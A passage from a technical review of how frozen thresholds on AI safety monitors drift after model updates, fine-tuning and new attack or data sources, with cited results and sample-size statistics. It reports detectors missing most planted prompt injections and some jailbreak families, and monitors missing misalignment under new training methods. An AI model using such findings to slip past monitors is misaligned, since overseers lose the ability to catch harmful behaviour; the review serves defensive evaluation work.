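In all ten cases where the false-positive rate at least doubled, the detection rate rose as well. The probe had become more sensitive, and users would have seen more false alarms. For the first Mistral update, Shire and Kim also tested the probe on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the share flagged at one layer rose from 5.3% to 48.0%. The last row of the table shows the opposite failure, and the AUROC can't be used to tell which of the two has occurred.

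Duan had already found that a probe often goes stale because the model's internal signal moves out of line with the probe, even though the signal survives. Duan concluded that developers can't detect this without measuring again. Shire and Kim's results show that the choice of measurement also matters. Under Duan's criteria, a probe is stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, and none of the 18 cases met either criterion.

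With a less strict target, the false-positive rate changed by smaller multiples. It at least doubled or halved in six of the 18 cases with a target of 5%, compared with 11 at 1%. This is roughly what one would expect from a normal curve. In the previous section, a rise of half a standard deviation took a 1% rate to 3.4%. The same rise would take a 5% rate to 12.6%, which is a smaller multiple but adds about three times as many false alarms.

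### How shift and spread explain the change

Shire and Kim asked whether two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the safe scores, could account for the new false-positive rate. Their two-moment model takes each safe score x from before the update and converts it to

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The share of converted scores at or above the old threshold is the model's estimate of the new false-positive rate. The conversion moves and stretches the old distribution but otherwise keeps its shape.

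An invented example shows why the spread matters. Suppose safe scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so 1% of them exceed the threshold of 43.3. If an update raises the mean to 24, the false-positive rate becomes 2.7%. If it instead raises the standard deviation to 12, the rate becomes 2.6%. If it does both, the rate becomes 5.4%.

The next table shows the share of cases in which the estimated change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. For this table, Shire and Kim counted each layer they examined as a separate case. A rate "moved" if it changed by more than a factor of 1.5.

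| Cases | Shift and spread | Shift alone |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, rate moved (120 cases) | 86% | 27% |
| Phase 2, all (63 cases) | 90% | 73% |
| Phase 2, rate moved (22 cases) | 77% | 41% |

Before they had any test scores from the second phase, Shire and Kim predicted that the model would succeed in at least 80% of its 63 cases. It succeeded in 90%. This is therefore strong evidence for the model, though many of the cases were easy because the rate had hardly changed. The rows for rates that did change are a harder test, but Shire and Kim selected those cases after seeing the scores.

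The statistical model can explain an update's effect but not predict it, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from running prompts through the updated model.

### Checking the rate without new labels

An operator can run the updated model on the stored benign prompts that originally set the threshold. Their labels still apply, so nobody has to label anything new. Shire and Kim's check assumes that scores follow a normal curve and estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

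G = [1 − Φ((τ − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((τ − μ₀)/σ₀)].

Here τ is the frozen threshold and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. In the invented example, G is 5.4% divided by 1%, or 5.4. The check gives a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It uses means and standard deviations from the calibration prompts only, and Shire and Kim compared its warnings with the real change on separate test prompts.

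They compared several such checks across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. "Damaged" means the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check after an update | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate, from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts that reach the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
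| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Fall in AUROC, by two of Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two whole distributions, so it also reacts to changes that have little effect near the threshold. The direct count is nearly as good as the estimate and needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. But only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts reach a 1% threshold before the update, so chance affects the count. The estimate uses every score but can be wrong if the upper tail isn't normal. An operator could easily run both the count and the estimate.

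Both checks work better for some updates than for others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate missed about two-thirds of the few damaged layers. Neither check measures the detection rate, because that requires prompts known to be harmful.

### Setting the threshold again

If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can calculate a new 1% threshold from the same stored prompts' scores under the updated model. Shire and Kim did this for the nine cases of the first phase, and the average rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. With fresh benign prompts from the same source, it was between 0.96% and 1.02%.

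The new threshold doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. For the largest rise, the frozen threshold caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 79% after it, while the new threshold caught 35%. On the other dataset, the same update reduced detection from 71% to 63% once the threshold was reset. In the other seven cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose above it.

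The operator must keep the text of the prompts, because the old scores alone are useless with a new model. The prompts must also resemble the traffic the threshold is meant for. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous paper, under review in October 2026, which found that resetting with prompts from a different population left the rate off target. A later section covers whether an operator should reset a threshold at all and how resetting affects earlier test results.

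Correcting the activations was less reliable than correcting the threshold. Duan had repaired stale probes by mapping the new model's activations back to the old model's, which restored much of their AUROC. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on 27 cases (updates and fine-tuned models or dataset pairings). The false-positive rate was still wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map and in 13 with the other. The AUROC was acceptable in every case, so a developer who checked only that would have thought the repair had worked.

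### Why the two phases can't be compared

Large changes in the false-positive rate were much more common in the first phase than in the second. As noted in the previous section, the prompt format and the data also changed, so this difference does not establish that thresholds are safer when the old model already follows instructions.

There are other reasons for caution. Shire and Kim chose the second-phase updates by a rule written beforehand, but they had no such rule for the first phase, so it could have included an unusually large share of damaging updates. In three of the second-phase cases, the update also changed the text the model received, for example by adding a default system message. Two of those three are the only cases in that phase where the false-positive rate at least doubled.

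The second-phase results also depend on how the probe reads the model. In the main analysis, it averages activations over the user's message. When Shire and Kim read only the last position of the prompt, none of the nine rates doubled, and in two of the three cases with changed text, the rate instead fell to half or less. They also reselected the layer for that analysis, so the change in position may not be the only cause.

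In the anonymous paper, thresholds set with a 5% target drifted less after updates to already post-trained models than after updates to base models. This is some evidence that the starting model affects drift, but a proper test would use the same format, data and reading position for both kinds of update.

### What a test on later data leaves open

A temporal hold-out tests only the changes that happen to occur during it, and Khilar's 17 weeks cover one late spring and summer on one service. Ordinary coordination had roughly doubled since the development weeks, and it could rise again. In OLMo-2, going from the base model to its first fine-tuned version multiplied the false-positive rate by nearly six, while each of the last two post-training steps changed it by about 5%. An operator whose first two updates were those last two steps might have decided that updates were harmless.

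Neighbouring periods also tend to resemble each other, so the next period is an easy test. Suppose that safe scores in the invented grid follow a normal curve and rise by a tenth of a standard deviation each period. The true false-positive rate would be 1.3% after one period, which is within the 2% limit for the observed rate. It would be 2.1% after three periods, 3.4% after five and 9.2% after ten. A pass on A2 and B2 would therefore be little evidence that the threshold would still work if the developer left it unchanged for years. The gap between the pilot set and the test should be at least as long as the threshold will stay in use.

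The amount of training between two versions is a poor measure of that gap. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral model on safety-related conversations. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate was 21 times the target after only 25 training steps and 10 times the target after 100. With a general instruction dataset, the rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target after 25 steps. They ran each kind of training only once, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the content of the training data matters more than the number of steps.

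Testing on data that already existed also weakens both studies. The 17 weeks came after Khilar's development weeks but ended about two years before the study appeared. Khilar kept them out of every design choice, but anyone designing a monitor in 2026 knows in general how chatbot use has developed since 2023. A developer working in April 2024 would not have known this.

If the monitor is a language model, its training data can also contain later information. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) analyses this problem for models that forecast events. A model asked whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023 may draw the answer from later news in its training data. Its measured error is then lower than it would have been with only the information available at the time. By the same reasoning, a monitor trained on later discussions of a jailbreak may detect it in old transcripts,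 although a monitor from that period would have missed it.

Restricting a test to old material is difficult. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter for pages published before a given date on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after that date, and for 41% a page gave the answer directly. One cause was that websites had updated old pages without changing their dates. Forecasts based on documents with strong leaks had a Brier score (a measure of error) of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for forecasts based on documents without leaks. The paper recommends using saved copies of web pages with reliable dates. The equivalent for a monitor would be to keep the model version, prompts and labelling rules from the pilot period and test with those.

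A prospective test gives stronger protection because the developer locks the threshold before the test period begins. Shire and Kim partly did this by recording their second-phase predictions before they had any test scores. But the models in that phase were already public, so the test could not include unreleased updates.

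## What has happened to frozen thresholds on new methods and sources?

Some frozen thresholds have kept both error rates low on new attack methods and new data, while others have missed most attacks or flagged a third of harmless items. The result depends on whether the new material changes the scores of harmless items, dangerous items, or both.

### Does the pilot set need examples of the new threat?

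Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) examined this question for image classifiers in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*. Their monitors are meant to flag images that the classifier has labelled wrongly, so a wrongly labelled image counts as dangerous and a correctly labelled one as safe. They combined three datasets, two neural networks and four scoring methods to make 24 monitors. They tested each monitor on nine threats separately: three sets of images from outside the classifier's categories, three distortions such as blur, and three kinds of deliberate attack.

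For each of the 216 pairs of monitor and threat, the group tuned the threshold on four pilot sets. One held only ordinary images. The others added the target threat, the eight other threats, or all nine. The test set always contained new ordinary images and new examples of the target threat.

Ordinary images plus the target threat gave the best thresholds. Adding the eight other threats instead of the target did not help overall. With the best tuning rule for each pilot set, ordinary images alone gave a better balance between catching errors and accepting correct labels, and F1 did not differ significantly. The other threats made the thresholds worse even when the target was included, because they outnumbered it and reduced its influence. In one example the group examined closely, the mixture of threats spread out the scores of both correct and incorrect labels, so the best threshold for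 the mixture worked poorly for the target.

These comparisons use ranks, so they show which pilot set tends to be better but not by how much. They also don't test calibration on safe items alone, because the group chose the threshold using the classifiers' errors on ordinary test images, of which they mislabelled between 7% and 27%.

Dang and colleagues mainly judged thresholds by measures that combine false alarms and misses. Blurred images add a new kind of safe item when the classifier still labels them correctly and a new kind of dangerous item when it doesn't, so a poor result could come from false alarms on the first or misses on the second. The 2026 language-model studies measure the two errors separately, using thresholds that were set for a stated false-positive rate and then frozen.

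### Two errors with separate causes

At a frozen threshold, the false-positive rate depends only on safe items, and the detection rate only on dangerous ones. Suppose we add dangerous transcripts to the invented grid, and all scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold is 43.3, and 1% of safe pilot transcripts score above it.

| Condition (invented) | Mean safe score | Mean dangerous score | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
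|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1 (pilot set) | 20 | 55 | 1% | 88% |
| C1 | 20 | 35 | 1% | 20% |
| D1 | 30 | 55 | 9% | 88% |

In D1, the new method changed how the monitor scores safe transcripts. A developer could have prevented the extra false alarms by including similar safe transcripts in the pilot set. In C1, safe transcripts score the same as before, and only the kind of danger is new. Adding more safe transcripts to the pilot set would have left the threshold at 43.3, and the monitor would still have missed 80% of the dangerous transcripts.

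Calibrating a threshold on safe items can therefore protect the false-positive rate, provided that later safe items resemble those in the pilot set. Attacks don't affect this rate, however unusual they are, because it is measured only on safe items. Calibrating on safe items alone can't guarantee a detection rate, because the scores of safe items don't limit what dangerous items will score.

Adding dangerous items to the pilot set can limit misses, but only for dangers that resemble those items. New attack methods also often require the monitor to read new kinds of safe material. If attackers begin hiding instructions in documents, the monitor has to read harmless documents too, so both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate can change.

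### When safe material is new

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how well thresholds transfer from curated prompts to prompts from real users. They compared five jailbreak detectors on each of four language models. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals, and the fifth measures how improbable the text is. The researchers set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations. The false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model on ToxicChat, and in 19 of the 20 on WildChat.

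With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most of the rates on ToxicChat were higher than that. When the group calibrated one detector, MTK, on equally small samples from ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms there than it had with the Dolly threshold. The source of the prompts therefore mattered more than their number. MTK compares each prompt with stored examples, some of which came from Dolly, and this may have made other Dolly prompts look unusually safe. That can't be the whole explanation, because detectors that don't use Dolly had the same problem.

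Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still imperfectly. When the group calibrated MTK on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested it on other ToxicChat prompts, the false-positive rate was between 3.2% and 5.4% on all four models. A developer who expects real users should therefore take the safe part of the pilot set from real use.

The better threshold also lowered detection rates, because much of the apparent protection had come from a threshold that was too low. A linear probe on the model Vicuna caught 77% of attacks, averaged over twelve families, with the threshold from Dolly, but only 40% with the one from ToxicChat. On Llama-2 the figures were 95% and 71%.

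A change in what users ask for can have the same effect as a change of source. Xiao tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier, as an email guardrail. It flagged none of the calibration replies, but when the templates and formats were new, it flagged 7.8% of one model's safe replies and 35.9% of the other's. Each set of 192 test replies came from only 24 request templates, so the replies weren't independent, and the 7.8% is weaker evidence of a real change than the 35.9%. The replies were split equally among four tasks: acknowledging a message, paraphrasing, quoting, and reusing a template.

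At the guardrail's default threshold, nearly all the false alarms occurred when the user had asked for text to be copied, either as a quotation or from a template. Those two tasks made up half the test, so the false-positive rate would probably be lower in a mailbox where people seldom ask for them.

Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms made the guardrail miss almost all working attacks. Xiao counted a planted instruction as working if it made the next two agents in a chain carry out a harmless calculation that nobody had requested. The default threshold caught 11 of the 19 replies that carried a working instruction, and the calibrated threshold caught one. In the earlier experiment with shared templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms, which would have looked like a perfect transfer if only false alarms had been reported, but it missed all 13 working instructions.

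### When the attack is new

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three published prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold so that 1% of 399 safe prompts from one collection exceeded it, then froze it. The tests covered that collection and three others, one of which supplied both kinds of attack planted in documents.

| Test data | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
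|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Direct prompts (source of the threshold) | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in documents that change the model's task | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| *Safe items flagged* | | | |
| Direct prompts (source of the threshold) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
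| Safe prompts from the jailbreak collection | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Documents with nothing planted in them | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Harmless prompts with words typical of attacks | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The share of attacks missed ranges from 1% to 97%, but new material doesn't account for all the misses. The detectors already missed more than half of the attacks in the collection used to set the threshold. They flagged 1.0% of the safe prompts in that collection because the threshold was chosen to give that rate on those same prompts.

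ProtectAI-v2 transferred well to jailbreaks. It flagged 1.3% of safe prompts, close to the target, and missed fewer attacks than in the original collection. Biswas attributes the good results on jailbreaks to their similarity to the data the detectors were built to catch. The threshold was set without these jailbreaks, but the detector may have been trained on similar ones.

The larger Prompt Guard missed only 1% of jailbreaks but flagged 16.6% of the safe prompts in that collection. Its threshold did not transfer, because an operator who had asked for 1% false alarms would have received many times more. The detector missed fewer attacks when they were scams planted in documents than when they were direct prompts, even though its AUROC was lower on the documents (0.894 against 0.942). Safe documents also scored higher than safe direct prompts, so more attacks and more safe items crossed the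 threshold.

All three detectors did worst on planted instructions that change the model's task. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.42 on these, which is worse than chance, so changing its threshold would not fix the problem. Biswas also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector and froze its threshold in the same way. It ranked these attacks well, with an AUROC of 0.909, but missed 80.5% of them at that threshold. It flagged 0.1% of safe documents, below the 1% target, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would have thought the threshold was working better than planned.

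Biswas ran the planted instructions against two small language models, and just over 40% of them worked. Attacks that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard missed succeeded about as often as those they caught, so the missed attacks were not simply weak ones. The samples are fairly small, with 60 scams and 150 task-changing instructions, and both use the same safe documents.

Detection rates can vary just as much when the false-positive rate is on target. With thresholds from ToxicChat, MTK's false-positive rate was close to the 5% target in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests. MTK caught between 73% and 96% of jailbreaks collected from real users, depending on the language model. For AutoDAN, a family of automatically generated jailbreaks, it caught more than 90% on the two Llama models, 74% on Vicuna and 11% on Mistral. At a stricter target of 1%, none of the detectors that use internal signals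 caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although one had a mean AUROC of 0.962.

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested whether examples of a missed family would help MTK detect it. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored harmful examples with examples of that family, then recalculated the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of the family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary harmful examples had almost no effect. On Mistral, the targeted replacement lowered detection of the family from 44% to 32%, and of the others from 47% to 10%.

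Dang and colleagues changed only the data used to set the threshold, whereas this experiment also changed the scores. Both experiments suggest that examples of the expected threat often help against it. The Mistral result shows that a developer still has to test the change against every other known attack.

### A threshold that worked on new training data

The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* did much better on data it had not seen. A later revision of the paper describes an alarm that works differently from the earlier one with a threshold of 0.5. The monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through each training checkpoint and measures how far the model's average activation has moved from its value at the start of training along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. A statistical model called a random forest uses these seven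 numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if the measured share is above 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted share exceeds the same cutoff.

The researchers fitted the monitor on four datasets: insecure code, a mixture that included answers to harmful requests, bad medical advice, and school mathematics. They tested it on three others, which contained number sequences, risky financial advice, and subtly wrong professional advice. The test covered 36 training runs and 468 checkpoints across four language models. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

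One reason for caution is that the paper compares three statistical models on the held-out data. The random forest had the best results. Another model missed about as few dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones, and a developer who had to choose before seeing these results might have chosen it.

The researchers used a fourth dataset to test whether the monitor responds to harmful content or to any fine-tuning. They paired dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports with harmless ones and trained separate models on the two sets. In Llama, harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as harmful training did, so a monitor that measured only the amount of movement could easily have raised false alarms. The frozen monitor flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. In all six missed checkpoints, the true share of misaligned answers was between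 6.1% and 8.3%, slightly above the limit.

Part of this success may come from similarity between the datasets, since the pilot set included bad medical advice and two of the three original test sets also contained bad advice. To check, the researchers added the other available datasets to the pilot set, excluded all three harmful-advice datasets, and refitted the monitor. It then missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed extreme sports, it missed 68%. The remaining datasets did not make every model dangerous, so for some models the monitor had few dangerous examples to learn from. The dangerous examples apparently need not share a subject with the new danger, but the pilot set must contain enough of them for each model.

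### From new data to a new training method

All the training runs in those tests used LoRA, so the tests held out the data but not the training method. In a separate test, the researchers held out the method by applying the same monitors and threshold to models trained by full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights.

The false-positive rate stayed between 0% and 2.6%, but the monitors missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. The AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, which suggests that much of the problem was the level of the scores. The paper links this to the pace of training. Activations kept moving for about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps of full fine-tuning, so the same movement no longer corresponded to the same amount of misalignment. As in C1 of the invented grid, the false-positive rate did not reveal the extra misses.

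Changing the language model gave mixed results. Monitors fitted on the four smaller models transferred well to Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint, while a simpler linear monitor missed 34.5%. On the new datasets, the random forest had done better, missing 1.8% to the linear monitor's 16.6%. Success on one kind of new condition was therefore a poor guide to success on another. Refitting the random forest on Qwen's own training runs reduced its misses to 16.4%.

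The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration didn't fix this. This is probably because the monitor measures change since the start of training, and these models had less left to change.

### Recognising an unfamiliar source of attacks

If a threshold's detection rate is known only for familiar attacks, an operator would benefit from knowing when an unfamiliar one arrives. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built an alarm meant to sound when a stream of attack prompts matches none of the known sources. They define a source as one attack method used against one language model.

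For each prompt x and known source k, the detector measures how far the model's internal representation of x lies from the centre of that source. It compares this distance with those of n calibration prompts from the source:

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1).

A small p means the prompt would be unusual for that source. The detector averages −ln p over the last ten prompts, separately for each source, and keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the source that fits best. It uses the lowest because a prompt from one known source will usually look unusual for all the others. It raises an alarm if this lowest average stays at or above the threshold for three prompts in a row.

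For prompts that come from a given source, p is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so −ln p averages about 1. In one version of the experiment, the threshold for this average was 2.386. A new source therefore raised an alarm only if its p-values against the most similar known source had a geometric mean of about 0.09 or less.

Qian and colleagues set the threshold using known sources only. In the main test, they chose the most sensitive threshold that raised an alarm on at most 1% of validation streams from a single known source and at most 5% of validation streams that switched between two known sources. They left out each of eleven attack methods in turn, over 330 configurations, and tested streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the new source halfway through.

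The detector raised no false alarms in 1,835 streams from a single known source, but when a new source appeared, it detected the change in only 46% of streams. A second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, also raised no false alarms and detected the new source in 65%.

New sources were harder to detect when they resembled a known one. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the separation from the nearest known source. The group calculated that separation from the same −ln p values that trigger the alarm, so the correlation isn't independent confirmation. The calculation also requires prompts from the new source, so an operator couldn't use it to predict which future attacks the detector will miss.

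The alarm did add some protection when the group combined it with existing detectors and replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2. MTK alone stopped 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding the ten-prompt detector raised this to 47.1%, and adding the cumulative one raised it to 49.7%. With Prompt Guard 2, the same additions raised the share from 30.4% to 37.4% and 40.0%. These figures hold only if sending a prompt for stricter review always prevents the harm.

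Every stream in the study consisted of attack prompts, so the absence of false alarms doesn't extend to ordinary users. Their prompts don't come from any known attack source either, so they could set off the alarm. An operator would first have to separate attacks from harmless traffic, which requires another monitor with its own threshold.

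## How many conditions does a threshold claim need?

For a claim about new conditions, the sample size is the number of held-out conditions, however many transcripts each one contains. To show with 95% confidence that a frozen threshold would fail in fewer than 10% of new conditions, a developer needs to test it on 29 independent conditions with no failures. The invented grid has only six held-out conditions, and they aren't independent.

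### Counting weeks instead of windows

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, one version of Khilar's monitor raised no false alarms in 960 clean windows of traffic. If the windows were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below about 0.3%. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share trends and many users. Khilar therefore treats the week as the independent unit, which raises the limit to about 12%. In the later frozen run, the monitor's false-positive rate was 1.9%, about six times the smaller limit but well within the larger one.

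Pseudoreplication is the mistake of pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the term to Hurlbert. It also cites Miller's warning that when an evaluation samples several answers to each question, a standard error computed across all the answers is wrong, because answers to the same question aren't independent.

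### How much information do similar transcripts carry?

The usual correction comes from survey research, where Kish described it in 1965. If each condition supplies n transcripts, the design effect is

1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between conditions. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies this to text classifiers. Dividing the number of transcripts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent transcripts that would be equally informative.

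If the average false-positive rate is 1%, a ρ of 0.01 means that the true rates of different conditions have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. With 500 transcripts per condition, even a ρ this small gives a design effect of 5.99, so the 3,000 held-out transcripts in the invented grid carry as much information as about 500 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many transcripts from the same six conditions would raise that only to 588, and no number of transcripts from them could raise it above 600.

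Spreading the same 3,000 transcripts over more conditions works much better:

| Conditions (invented, ρ = 0.01) | Transcripts in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 500 | 5.99 | 501 |
| 30 | 100 | 1.99 | 1,508 |
| 60 | 50 | 1.49 | 2,013 |
| 300 | 10 | 1.09 | 2,752 |

Conditions with few transcripts are hard to judge individually. A condition with an underlying false-positive rate of 4% would produce only two false alarms on average in 50 transcripts. Many small conditions are good for estimating the average rate, but a developer who wants to know which conditions fail needs several hundred transcripts from each.

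The correlation can also be far higher than 0.01. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions per underlying rule. Across 30 language models, ρ averaged 0.90, so a model's answers to questions on the same rule were nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The design effect was about 40, so thousands of questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for the correlation increased the margin of error for an accuracy of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. In the four closest comparisons between top models, no difference was statistically significant once each rule counted as one observation.

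When a developer has few conditions, the variation between them is also hard to estimate. To allow for this, Anglin replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 in a 95% interval with a value from the t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are clusters. For six conditions the multiplier is 2.57, and the effective sample size in the grid drops from 501 to 291. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts from each, 95% intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time without this adjustment and 94.7% with it.

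Other standard corrections need more clusters than most monitoring studies could supply. *GYROval* cites Cameron and Miller for a minimum of about 50. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

### Which unit matches the claim?

A correction for similarity between transcripts has to address the right kind of similarity. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) demonstrate this in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* with classifiers that recognise activities such as walking and sitting from wearable sensors. Researchers usually cut each recording into overlapping windows and score every window. When the windows overlapped by 75%, the number of test cases nearly quadrupled, but the information in them grew only by a factor of 1.75 to 1.94.

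Shi and colleagues distinguish claims about the recordings already collected, about new recordings of the same people, and about new people. They simulated pairs of equally accurate classifiers and counted how often a test wrongly found a difference for new people, which should have happened 5% of the time.

| What the test treated as the unit | Wrongly found a difference |
|---|---|
| Each window | 72.4% |
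| Each window, corrected for similarity over time within a recording | 66.2% |
| Each person | 5.5% |

The correction for time barely helped because it left out the differences between people. Similarly, a developer could correct for repeated prompts within A2 and still not know how much A2 differs from a condition with a new method.

The choice of unit also changes the results on real data. In one comparison, Shi and colleagues tested two classifiers on about 42,000 windows from 22 people, and their accuracies differed by 0.07 percentage points. The 95% interval for this difference was −0.36 to 0.50 for the recordings already collected. For new people, the estimate was the same, but the interval was about eleven times as wide, from −4.55 to 4.69.

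Using people as the unit is correct, but it makes real differences harder to find. In another simulation, the test based on people detected a true difference of two percentage points only 14% of the time. Tests based on windows would have reported more differences, but they also reported more when there were none.

### How many passes in a row?

Suppose that a threshold fails in a share f of all the conditions where a developer might use it, and that the held-out conditions are independent draws from them. The chance of passing in all k held-out conditions is (1 − f)ᵏ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

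f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

For large k, this is close to 3/k. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the reasoning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and uses it to judge safety benchmarks. The same formula gives the minimum pilot set size in Gao's rule and, with k = 24, Khilar's 12%.

If a threshold passes in all six held-out conditions, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in new conditions is 39%. This is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate. A threshold that fails in 39% of conditions would still pass six times in a row about one time in twenty. If the threshold fails in one of the six conditions, the limit rises to 58%.

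The next table gives the number of conditions needed for stronger claims. As in the earlier section, a condition fails if more than 10 of its 500 safe transcripts raise an alarm. The last column assumes a true false-positive rate of exactly 1% in every condition, so just over 1% of conditions would fail by chance.

| Claim about the share of conditions that fail (95% confidence) | Conditions needed with no failures | Conditions needed with one failure | Chance that a threshold with a true 1% rate has no failures |
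|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 14 | 22 | 83% |
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 68% |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 46% |

So even a threshold that is exactly on target in all 59 conditions would probably fail at least once. A developer can plan for this by allowing one failure, but has to write that allowance into the lock before testing.

These numbers are hard to reach when each condition takes a long time to collect. If a condition is a week of traffic, collecting 59 takes more than a year, and collecting the 299 needed to show a failure rate below 1% takes nearly six.

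### One failure among six conditions

Suppose that the six held-out conditions of the invented grid give these results:

| Condition (invented) | False alarms in 500 safe transcripts | False-positive rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 3 | 0.6% | Pass |
| B2 | 4 | 0.8% | Pass |
| C1 | 5 | 1.0% | Pass |
| D1 | 7 | 1.4% | Pass |
| C2 | 10 | 2.0% | Pass |
| D2 | 16 | 3.2% | Fail |

There are 45 false alarms in 3,000 transcripts, a rate of 1.5%. If we treat the transcripts as independent, the 95% interval is about 1.1% to 2.0%. This looks reassuring against a limit of 2%, but it ignores clear differences in the false alarm rate between conditions. If all the conditions had the same true rate, chance would produce a spread this wide in their observed rates less than 1% of the time.

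An operator about to use the monitor in a seventh condition wants to know how high the rate might be there. If the rates of different conditions follow a normal curve, the upper prediction limit is

mean + t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where s is the standard deviation of the k observed rates and t comes from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new condition's own deviation from the mean and the 1/k for uncertainty about the mean. Here the mean is 1.5%, s is 0.97 percentage points and t is 2.015, so the 95% upper limit is about 3.6%.

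| Question (invented results) | 95% interval or upper limit |
|---|---|
| What is the average rate in these six conditions? | 1.1% to 2.0% |
| What is the average rate across all conditions like these? | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| How high might the rate be in one more condition of the same size? | 3.6% |

If a developer reports only the first row, a reader could easily mistake it for an answer to the last question, even though the arithmetic is correct.

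The upper limit of 3.6% also depends on assuming that false-positive rates follow a normal curve, which is doubtful because they can't fall below zero and often have a long upper tail. If the logarithms of the rates follow a normal curve instead, the upper limit is 4.9%. Six conditions are too few to tell which assumption is better.

Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, six conditions can't give a 95% limit. If the six conditions and a new one are exchangeable, the new one has a one in seven chance (about 14%) of having the highest rate, and so of exceeding 3.2%. Lowering that chance to 5% would take 19 held-out conditions, and lowering it to 1% would take 99.

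### Six conditions, two new methods, one later period

Even six is too high a count of independent conditions in the invented grid, because C1 and C2 share a training method, as do D1 and D2, and A2 and B2 use methods already in the pilot set. If method C happens to produce low scores on safe transcripts, C1 and C2 will probably both pass, and the second pass will add little evidence about other new methods.

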